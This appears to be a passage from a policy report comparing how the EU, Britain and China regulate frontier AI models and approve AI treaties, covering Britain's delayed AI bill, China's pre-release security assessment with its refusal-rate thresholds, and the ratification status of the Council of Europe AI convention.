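Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The king's speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Ministers had in mind a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute still depends on developers' cooperation, and by December 2026 Parliament had passed no law on frontier models.

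The main evidence that Trump's election delayed the bill is a February 2025 report in The Guardian. Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but put it off to align with his administration and keep AI companies interested in Britain. That same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

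The sources were anonymous, and the government said it remained committed to legislation. Domestic politics may also explain the delay. Ministers left the bill out of the king's speech while Joe Biden was still president, and they spent much of the next year fighting musicians and authors over whether developers could train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, postponed the bill to a later session of Parliament, saying he wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. American pressure probably explains part of the delay, but the evidence doesn't show that the bill would have passed without it.

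The United States has shown that it will link technology to trade. In December 2025 it suspended a technology partnership with Britain over unrelated complaints, reportedly including food standards and the British tax on digital services. British ministers had already postponed the bill twice by then, so the suspension cannot explain those delays, though it may have made the ministers more cautious.

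### China: approval before release

China comes closest to requiring official approval before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

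The company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there try the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing, and the process can take months. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

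Numbers like these make the rule unusually easy to apply, but it targets different dangers from American and European law. Most of the 31 risks the standard lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or violations of people's rights, and none concerns a model escaping its developer's control. The rule also exempts models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad, so a Chinese laboratory could run a dangerous model on its own servers without registering it, much as an American one could. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is voluntary.

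The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the rule, citing broader laws on cybersecurity and data. The national legislature did not vote on it. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025.

### What a Chinese ratification is worth

On paper, China's treaty procedure resembles other countries'. The State Council negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) must ratify important ones, including those that conflict with Chinese law. The Standing Committee has about 175 members and acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself. Withdrawal follows the same procedure as approval.

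In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide. The full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill put before it. Its Standing Committee did reject a change to the highway law in 1999, by a single vote, and passed it six months later.

This makes China's promises more reliable in one respect. If Xi Jinping agreed to an AI treaty, the other side would not need to worry, as it would with the United States, that legislators would reject it or that an election would bring in a president who wanted to leave.

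But the same control means that nobody in China can hold the leadership to a promise it no longer wants to keep. China's legislature approved the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong's future, but in 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman said it no longer had practical significance. If the Party told the Cyberspace Administration to stop enforcing an AI rule, China has no independent court or parliamentary committee that could object.

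A Chinese negotiator also gains little by saying that legislators will reject a demand, because foreign governments know that the legislature is not independent. China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and for decades officials have said that the National People's Congress is considering it. Most outsiders assume that Beijing is waiting for the United States to ratify the treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Chinese leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests instead, to show that a concession would be politically risky at home. Such protests seem unlikely over compute thresholds.

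Local officials in China can fail to carry out even a sincere promise by the central government. In 1995 China agreed to act against factories that were pirating American music and software, but local officials protected many of them, and a year later the United States was threatening sanctions again. A provincial government that had paid for a big data centre might be just as reluctant to let inspectors shut it down. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to ask for things they can check themselves, such as data centre inspections, and to give less weight to a vote in Beijing.

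### One treaty, three procedures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence sets general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold, doesn't require anyone to approve a model, and excludes national security. It is therefore useful for studying how governments approve an AI treaty, but not for judging whether they would accept a strict one.

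The EU followed the full Article 218 procedure for the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission negotiated on a mandate from the Council and signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council concluded the convention in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May, 20 months after signing.

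The vote was easy partly because the EU had promised almost nothing new. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Legislators had settled the hard questions in the AI Act two years earlier. The decision also requires the Commission to stay silent on national security at the convention's meetings, since that remains a matter for each member state. Member states would therefore have to make any promise about military AI themselves.

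Britain also signed the convention on the first day, but neither it nor the United States had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain may be able to ratify without passing its AI bill. Each party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has said it will, or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. A government could argue that its existing laws on data protection and discrimination are enough.

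China has not signed the convention. It took no part in the negotiations, and states that did not participate can join only once the convention is in force.

The convention may not take effect for some time. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe). Of the 21 signatories, only the EU has ratified. It counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 member states can't provide the three either, because the Council of the EU decided that only the EU should join. The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Even if enough of them ratified this month, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

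| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety conditions for frontier models | Parliament and the Council, by law; the Commission enforces them | Parliament, which has passed none yet | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Official approval before release | No, but the Commission can have a model recalled | No; developers volunteer for tests | Yes, for most public chatbots in mainland China |
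| Who negotiates | The Commission, on the Council's instructions | Ministers | The State Council, under the Party's leaders |
| Who must approve a binding AI agreement | The Council and Parliament | Nobody has to vote for it, but the Commons can keep delaying it | The NPC Standing Committee for important treaties, the State Council for others |
| What gives it effect at home | The agreement itself, usually with an EU law | An act of Parliament | Laws or agency rules |
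| Who can withdraw | The Council, with Parliament's consent in the Energy Charter case | Ministers, unless leaving would remove rights in British law | The body that approved it |
| Framework Convention on AI | Ratified in May 2026 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
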